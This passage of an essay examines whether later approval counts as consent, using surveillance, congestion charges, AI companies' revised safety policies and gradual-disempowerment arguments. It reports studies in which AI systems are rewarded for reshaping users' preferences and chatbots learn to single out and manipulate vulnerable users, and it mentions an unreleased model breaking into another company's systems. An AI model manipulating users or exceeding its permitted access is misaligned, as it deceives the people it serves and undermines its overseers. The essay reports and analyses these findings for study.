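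But Hume did not conclude that such governments are illegitimate. He thought people should obey a government because society couldn't survive without one, and that holding power for a long time gives a ruler some authority because revolutions cause disorder. A defender of police cameras could argue similarly that they catch dangerous people with few drawbacks, whether or not the public ever agreed to them. That is a more honest defence than claiming tacit consent, but it needs evidence of the benefits. Hume's point about disorder doesn't support it much, since a city can switch off its cameras without causing that kind of disorder.

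### Elster's fox

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. If we judge the fox's welfare only by whether it gets what it wants, keeping it away from the grapes does it no harm. Elster considered this a serious problem for any theory that takes people's wants as given.

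Adaptive preference differs from digital resignation. Resigned shoppers still want control over their data and say so when a pollster asks. If their preferences had adapted, they would no longer want that control, and a survey of current opinion wouldn't detect their old objection.

Elster accepted that some changes of mind come from learning. Someone who tries a thing they expected to hate and finds that they like it has a better informed preference than before. We can distinguish learning from adaptation by restoring the missing option. An adaptive preference tends to reverse, while a learned one should survive. For example, a town could switch off its cameras for a few months and see whether residents ask for them back.

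### Being glad about an interference

Philosophers have discussed later approval most directly in arguments about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually recognise that the restrictions were wise. Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977, and critics soon attacked it.

*A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) argues that approval given afterwards can count as consent, but separates consent from gratitude. Donald VanDeVeer, a critic of the idea of subsequent consent, had imagined a gang that knocks a traveller unconscious, so that the traveller misses a plane that later explodes. The traveller is glad to have missed the flight but can still demand compensation from the gang. Chwang takes consenting to mean not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation,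 which people can do after the event as well as before it.

Chwang defends later consent by arguing that prior consent has the same faults. Wishful thinking can distort a person's view of an interference beforehand, just as nostalgia can afterwards. Someone relying on later approval may never get it because the other person dies first, but a surgeon can also be deceived about whether a patient agreed to an operation.

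This comparison works less well for a technology. A company can advertise a product before launch, but after launch it also influences what people are used to, what alternatives they have and how much they know about the product's failures. The company therefore usually has more influence over approval given afterwards than over approval given beforehand.

Chwang's definition also requires more than approval in an opinion poll. A resident who supports police cameras overall may still want compensation for a wrongful stop. And even if four in five residents give up their right to complain, they can't give up that right for everyone else.

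In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) doubts that later consent can make an act consensual. She discusses a woman who asked her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she lost her nerve. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent.

Sun thinks consent should be hard to give and easy to withdraw, because acting on someone without permission wrongs them, whereas holding back usually doesn't. She limits her argument to people's bodies, so it doesn't directly cover cameras, which don't touch anyone. But a similar reason for caution applies to any practice that is easier to start than to stop.

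### Good reforms also create their own supporters

People come to approve of good reforms as well as bad ones. Many Stockholm residents came to support the city's congestion charge after it began. In 1990 Switzerland's highest court ordered the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden to let women vote in cantonal affairs, after its men had refused. People who have grown up there since hold views that the reform helped to shape. If their approval doesn't count for that reason, women's suffrage seems open to the same objection as surveillance.

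Refusing to count later approval as consent removes one argument for a practice but doesn't affect any others. The case for women's suffrage, for example, never depended on later approval, because women were entitled to vote whether or not the men who opposed it changed their minds.

The objection is stronger for something like a congestion charge, where no basic right settles the matter and people's experience of the charge is some of the best evidence about it. If we ignored that evidence, people who had never tried the charge would have the final word. Their preferences weren't neutral either, since they had grown used to free roads, and businesses that profited from driving had had decades to influence them.

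A middle position is to count later approval as consent if people know what things were like before, can still reverse the practice, and did not get their views from those who profit from it. The table applies these conditions to cases from earlier sections.

| Practice | Do people know the earlier state? | Can they reverse the practice? | Are their views free of influence from its promoters? |
|---|---|---|---|
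| Stockholm's congestion charge | Yes, they had just lived without it again | Yes, they voted on it | Partly; officials ran the trial |
| Gothenburg's congestion charge | Yes | No, the city kept it after losing a referendum | Partly |
| Recall, for its users | Yes | Yes, they can turn it off or uninstall it | Partly; Microsoft designs the prompts |
| Meta's AI training in Europe | Many do | Only for future training | No, Meta wrote the notices and the form |
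| British police face recognition | Few know much about how police use it | Only through Parliament | No, police and ministers publicise the arrests |

No case fully meets the third condition, so it is too strict. A weaker version would require that people still approve after hearing from critics and learning how the promoters tried to persuade them. The first condition should concern whether people know what things were like before, since many people in Stockholm misremembered their earlier opinion of the charge but knew what traffic had been like without it.

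Even if a practice meets all three conditions, later approval can authorise only its continuation. Stockholm's voters approved the permanent charge that began in 2007, but the 2006 trial had only the authority of the politicians who ordered it.

### An AI that changes the person who judges it

AI developers face this problem when they train a system to satisfy its users, because the system may be able to change what the users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a mathematical model of the problem in which the AI's actions affect how a person's preferences change.

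In their simplest example, an AI repeatedly chooses between showing a user called Bob conspiracy theories and leaving him alone. Seeing the theories turns Bob into a believer, and being left alone returns him to his natural state. In that state, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing the theories. As a believer, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing more. The table shows his total scores over ten rounds, starting from his natural state.

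| Whose preferences set the score | AI always leaves Bob alone | AI always shows the theories | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's in each round | 100 | 800 | Show the theories |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Show the theories |

The AI does the same things to Bob in every row, but the verdict depends on which of his preferences count. Judging by his preferences at the end amounts to relying on later approval, and it rewards the AI for turning him into someone who approves. Carroll and colleagues think a common way of training chatbots resembles this, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

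The result also depends on how many rounds are counted. If Bob's preferences in each round determine that round's score, converting him scores lower than not converting him over two rounds (0 points against 20) but higher over three (100 against 30).

Bob's initial preferences aren't always a safe standard. If he starts as a believer, an AI following that standard would try to keep him one, and to convert him back if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A permanent ban based on what the public thought in 2019 could have the same problem.

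They then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who would protect the original Bob would side with the later Diana, although the two cases are mathematically identical. No formula based only on the scores can give both answers, so somebody has to judge which influence is legitimate.

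Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find fault with all of them. Some reward the AI for influence that people would object to, while others are so cautious that the AI can do almost nothing. One of the most cautious lets the AI act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. For Bob and Diana, that rules out everything except leaving them alone. A similar rule for public policy would have blocked Stockholm's trial.

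The model assumes that we know each version's scores and can add them together, though whether they can be added is contested. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model from one person to a society with changing norms, but they don't do so.

Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues later tested the worry on language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. A high average rating could therefore conceal the manipulation of a few people.

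### Laws that expire unless somebody renews them

Another approach is to set the standard before a practice begins, when the practice can't yet have influenced it. A sunset clause does part of this by ending a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a practice the law permits stops if nobody acts, instead of continuing as it would under an ordinary law. This follows Sun's principle that permission should be harder to give than to withdraw.

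The American government used section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, to collect telephone records in bulk. Votes to renew the section did little to restrain this programme until the public knew about it. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it several times before Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Congress ended the programme in 2015, and the section lapsed in March 2020.

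Legislators' baselines may also have shifted by the time they vote on a renewal, as those of Britain's Parliament have on face recognition. The original law could counter this by requiring a comparison with conditions before the practice began, and by limiting, for example, the number of faces scanned and the rate of false alerts. Switching the practice off before the vote, as Stockholm did, gives people an even better comparison, but it may be harmful if the practice prevents serious crime.

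Expiry dates can also make it easier for a rejected capability to return. California's moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras had an expiry date, so it ended in 2023 without legislators having to act.

### Commitments that companies can rewrite

A company can fix a standard in advance by publishing a commitment. Elster called such arrangements precommitment and modeled the idea on Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Unlike Odysseus, a company can release itself from its commitment.

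After an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, Google let the contract lapse and promised in 2018 not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). In February 2025 it removed the passage containing these promises, titled "AI applications we will not pursue". According to NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), the new principles instead commit it to due diligence to align the technology with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of human rights.

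Google gave two reasons for removing the weapons language from its AI principles. It wrote that the technology "has evolved rapidly" since 2018 (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*), and it said that democracies should lead in AI development (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Neither reason explains why the original objection to weapons was mistaken. But the second points to changed circumstances, and someone could accept it while still remembering the 2018 pledge.

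OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it said it might release even one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version also had stronger requirements for reducing the risks that matter most. Experts disagreed about whether the changes were an improvement overall.

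The same revision dropped persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, a reason the blogger thezvi called "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The first version's highest threshold for persuasion had covered a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. Such a model could persuade people to give the approval that its owner later cites.

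Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a public commitment, restated in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pausing if it fell short. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, moved away from such firm commitments. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might relax them if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

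Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for external review. In April, version 3.1 made it clearer that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is much weaker than a duty to pause.

OpenAI changed direction in the summer of 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described stricter rules for training, testing and release.

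| Date | Company | Loosened | Tightened or added | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google | Pledges on weapons and surveillance removed | A promise of due diligence | Technology has changed; democracies should lead |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Release limit; persuasion no longer tracked | Stronger requirements for reducing some risks | Focus on the most severe harms |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Firm commitment to pause | Roadmap, risk reports, external review | Lessons from using the policy |
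| August–November 2026 | OpenAI | No major loosening announced | No live internet access in frontier training; written safety arguments; a review before each wider use | A breach and a model near the critical threshold |

Barkett and colleagues, who warn of a normalization of deviance at AI companies, suggested checking whether revisions follow safety information or competitors' moves. OpenAI made its rules stricter in 2026 after an accident, which looks like learning, but its 2025 revision explicitly allowed for rivals. Anthropic's revision could be a response to safety information or to competitors, because it cites experience but also has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. These are only three companies, and the reasons they published may not be the ones that persuaded them.

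The commitments did not stop any of these companies from changing its mind, but the original texts are useful when revisions come quickly. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and a reader who compared it only with version 3.3 would miss most of the changes since 2023.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to justify any material change within 30 days, but no one outside the company has to agree to the change.

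## What shifting baselines add to the argument for gradual disempowerment

When a company relaxes its safety policy, people at the company still make the decision. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about a longer process in which people everywhere make fewer of the decisions that matter. Companies, governments and individuals each replace some human work with AI because it is cheaper or better, and the replacements add up.

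### The argument in six premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work, spending and support.
3. AI can substitute for people in more and more roles. As institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
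4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
6. If all three drift in this way, people could end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", perhaps permanently.

The second premise is the least familiar. Even a dictator needs tax revenue, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from a government funded by taxes from AI companies. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, less of that money would reach people as wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people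 want.

The fifth premise explains why an ordinary remedy might not help. Suppose a government responds to lost jobs by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they depend more on the government, which depends less on them. A follow-up post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, points out that each such response is reasonable on its own, which makes it easy to miss the growing strain on whichever system has to keep humans in power.

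One objection to the argument is that political influence can outlast economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote and governments court them. A defender would reply that pensioners live among workers on whom the government still depends. Nobody has seen a state that needed almost none of its citizens, so we can't tell from history what would happen in one.

### What the argument says about noticing

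Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", but their explanation is almost entirely about coordination. Companies that profit from replacing people can use that money to influence politicians and public opinion, which helps them replace more people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* says less about why people might not notice that they are losing influence. Economic growth could mask a shift in who holds economic power. For example, a worker whose pay has doubled may focus on the raise and overlook their union's loss of bargaining power. People may also underestimate how far institutions depend on them, because they have never seen institutions that don't. And some harms may be impossible to recognise in advance. People could miss the loss for any of these reasons without changing their idea of what is normal.

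In the paper's simplified model, wages grow as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, people who judge automation by experience would approve of it during the years when it was easiest to stop. Learning from experience is usually a good reason to drop an objection, but here it would mislead them until wages collapsed, which would be hard to miss.

The paper comes closest to describing a shifting baseline when it discusses culture, which both shapes and reflects what people want. It also notes that researchers lack "external reference points" for measuring how well many social systems serve people. Neither passage includes the claim that people will judge each loss of influence against the previous one, so anyone who uses shifting baselines in the argument has to add it.

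### Three reasons people might not stop it

A process that most people dislike can continue because competition puts anyone who stops at a disadvantage. Suppose two rival firms each earn 10 if both keep human managers and 8 if both replace them with AI. If only one switches, it earns 14 and the other earns 5. Each firm earns more by switching, whatever its rival does, so both switch and earn 8 instead of 10. This can happen even if everyone involved remembers the old arrangement perfectly and still prefers it.

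People may also have lost the power to stop the process. A strike can't hurt a company that has no human staff, and a government with enough AI surveillance might stop a protest before it starts. Many people would then give up, as shoppers do when they stop objecting to data collection they can't prevent.

Or people may no longer see a loss, which is the only one of these explanations that involves a shifting baseline. Sahoo (2026) makes a strong version of this claim about culture in *Memetic Capture*. Sahoo argues that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but that cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing" because it changes the preferences people would use to judge it. Someone who grew up with AI friends and AI-written stories might not miss the human ones.

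The problem with this idea is that even contentment counts as evidence of harm. If people complain about AI in culture, they have noticed a loss, and if they don't, AI has captured them. A fairer test, suggested by Elster's fox, would be to give people who rely on AI companions a few months of good human company and then see whether they still want the AI.

| Why nobody stops the process | Do people still mind the loss? | What would help |
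|---|---|---|
| Competition makes stopping costly | Yes | A rule that binds every competitor |
| People have lost the power to stop it | Yes, though many are resigned | Little, unless they first regain some power |
| People no longer see a loss | Much less, or not at all | A record of how things were before |

The argument can succeed without shifting baselines. If competition is fierce enough and people's power declines, they will lose influence whether or not they notice. But laws and treaties can restrain competition, and people can still demand them while they have power. Kulveit and colleagues think such rules would be hard to keep, because a country that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind one that didn't. Even so, people should have some time in which they could act, and the argument needs an explanation of why they might not.

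A moving reference point could explain why people might not object to a gradual loss of influence while they can still reverse it. Suppose people's influence starts at 100 and falls by 3 points a year. They will object if they notice a loss of more than 20 points, and they can reverse the process until their influence drops below 40. If they remember the starting point, they object in the seventh year, when they still have thirteen years to reverse the process. If their reference point trails about five years behind, as it seems to for the weather, the loss they perceive never exceeds 15 points and they never object. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly people get used to having less influence.

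### Policy myopia as a rival explanation

People might also waste that period because they are busy with other problems. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, uses "policy myopia" for the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow structural risks. The paper imagines governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

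AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make brief, emotional issues look more urgent than slow-moving ones, so institutions put their money and staff into the brief ones. Repeated crises then use up the analysts and budgets needed for prevention, until institutions can no longer do long-term work even if they want to. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep operating on the values their designers gave them at the start, and people whose values later change lack the expertise to change the systems.

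In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years with standard ones, such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures follow from the simulations' assumptions and can't be checked against a real case, because no government of this kind exists.

Myopia and a shifted baseline would look alike from outside, but researchers could distinguish them by asking people to compare their influence over some institution with ten years earlier. Myopic respondents would report a serious loss but rank it below a current crisis, while respondents with a shifted baseline would say that little had changed. A careful record of earlier conditions would help people whose baseline had shifted. Myopic people would need something that forces the subject onto the agenda, such as the protected budgets for long-term work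 that Sahoo proposes.

Sahoo's paper on myopia concludes that a stable state of human irrelevance "would be invisible because it would be gradual", and also describes the erosion of people's economic role as invisible. Three months later, *Memetic Capture* called economic disempowerment "legible". The later view is more plausible for jobs, because people compare their wages with their bills every month. It is less convincing for decisions inside institutions, which most people never see.

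### From being watched to losing influence

Most of the earlier cases concern surveillance, and people can be watched more closely without losing any say in how their country is run. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three forms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2024: domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get things worth having; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A police van that scans faces causes none of these by itself. It gives officers more power over passers-by, who can still vote and complain.

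Surveillance matters to the argument mainly because it could weaken people's ability to resist. The Notting Hill Carnival operation did not do that, but the same cameras could identify everyone at a demonstration.

The cases about automated decisions come closer to disempowerment, because people hand over some judgement in them. Utah's agreement with Doctronic reduces doctors' part in prescription renewals by stages, and each stage looks small beside the last. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires much more for permanent disempowerment than handing a task to AI. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back. Utah can still end its trial, and Parliament can still ban face recognition vans, so neither case is close to meeting those conditions.

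The way institutions undo a refusal does transfer. Total Information Awareness, the expanded SAVE system and the live alerts in New Orleans all went ahead without the public having to change its mind. For gradual disempowerment, this is at least as worrying as a shifting baseline, since it suggests that institutions can hand decisions to AI without any public acceptance.

Other refusals have lasted: San Francisco and Boston kept their bans on police face recognition through at least 2025, and England has not brought back its exam algorithm. These cases are evidence against any claim that small steps always lead to acceptance, but they may not be a good guide to the economy. Cities don't lose residents to other cities by going without face recognition, but a company that refuses AI may lose customers to competitors that use it. Refusals should therefore be harder to keep wherever competition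 is strong.

### Signs of lost influence in chatbot conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. In one example, someone who wants to save a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write to the authorities. If the letter misstates the person's view, they have lost some influence even though nobody stopped them from writing.

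One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The model detected signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. At a rate of 0.076 per cent, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe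 potential to distort a user's view of reality.

The problems were concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and sent them unchanged, and a few later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

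Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted or judged against their own values got a thumbs up less often than average, probably because many of these users expressed regret. People seem to disapprove of this kind of influence only once they recognise it. But users were rating whole conversations and had no alternative to compare them with, and some may have wanted to be told what to do.

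The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible cause is that people grew more comfortable confiding in Claude and asking it for advice, which would be the closest thing in the study to a shifting baseline. But the people who leave ratings may also have changed, and new models came out during the year. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these causes, partly because they studied each conversation on its own and didn't follow individuals over time.

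The study falls far short of showing that humanity is losing control of its institutions. Two of its four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the paper suggests a link between the two kinds of loss. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If what those teams produce doesn't reflect their human members' values, institutions could drift from those values while people still hold all the jobs. A later study would need to look at workplaces to test this hypothesis.

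### Measuring influence against a fixed date

If shifting baselines are a real danger, somebody should record how much influence people have now, so that later comparisons don't start from a lower level. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much widely read or watched material people still create.

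*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that give people more influence from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who lets AI write all the code may be able to build things that once took a whole team. The post suggests also interviewing the people concerned.

A badly designed measure can also have a shifting baseline. *Memetic Capture* proposes an index of human influence over culture, with a regulatory review whenever one of its parts falls by more than a set number of points within twelve months. If the limit were five points, a part that fell by four points every year would lose 40 points in a decade without triggering a review. Sahoo also proposes fixed warning thresholds, which could catch a slow decline as long as they stayed fixed. But the citizens' assemblies that set them would meet again every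 18 months, and their members might by then regard the lower level as normal.

### Why people may push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each change feeds the next and almost nothing slows the process. Jedlička thinks history makes this implausible. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Psychologists also describe "reactance", in which people try to restore a freedom they feel is under threat. Countries differ too, so a process that goes smoothly in one may meet laws or revolts in another.

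Jedlička's main idea is that people may react to powerful AI before it exists. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A belief that AI is about to take over could instead prevent a takeover, by provoking laws and protests. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

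This objection weakens the idea that people won't see a loss more than it weakens the other two explanations. People who are angry about AI have evidently noticed something, but they may still lose. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI-equipped security forces to make it much harder. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest erupts "out of the blue". Kuran's theory of hidden opposition predicts the same pattern, but by the time people spoke up, they might have little power left.

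In the earlier model of a moving reference point, fast AI progress provokes more objection than slow progress, so shifting baselines explain disempowerment over fifty years better than disempowerment over five. But fast progress also leaves less time to turn objection into laws.

Many American voters already objected to AI data centres by the midterm elections of November 2026. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Democrats who had taken hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In exit polls, large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built in their community (CBS News, *Data centers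 were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

These results also bear on the premise that economic power leads to political power. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups, had announced about $100 million in backing from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder. Yet *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. One election can't refute the premise, but it shows that voters could still defeat a rich industry in 2026.

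It is less clear how much voters cared about AI itself. The exit polls found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, while a Republican pollster quoted by Mills found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Both can be true, because many people can care about an issue that very few rank first. Many objections were about electricity bills and water. But Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry because the world seemed to be "spinning faster and less and less in their control". That is one adviser's impression, but he describes something very close to the feeling that a fully shifted baseline would have removed.

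The choice of data centres as a target fits policy myopia quite well. People can see a data centre from the road, but few voters see the software that reviews a Medicare request. A county can vote to keep a data centre out while its largest employer replaces staff with AI that runs in another state. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, predicts more congressional oversight in the coming year, and Congress could look into uses of AI that local votes can't affect.

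Voters' baselines sometimes worked against the industry. When the pollster's team told focus groups that data centres support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more data centres. They had grown used to what earlier data centres provided and took that as a reason to refuse new ones.
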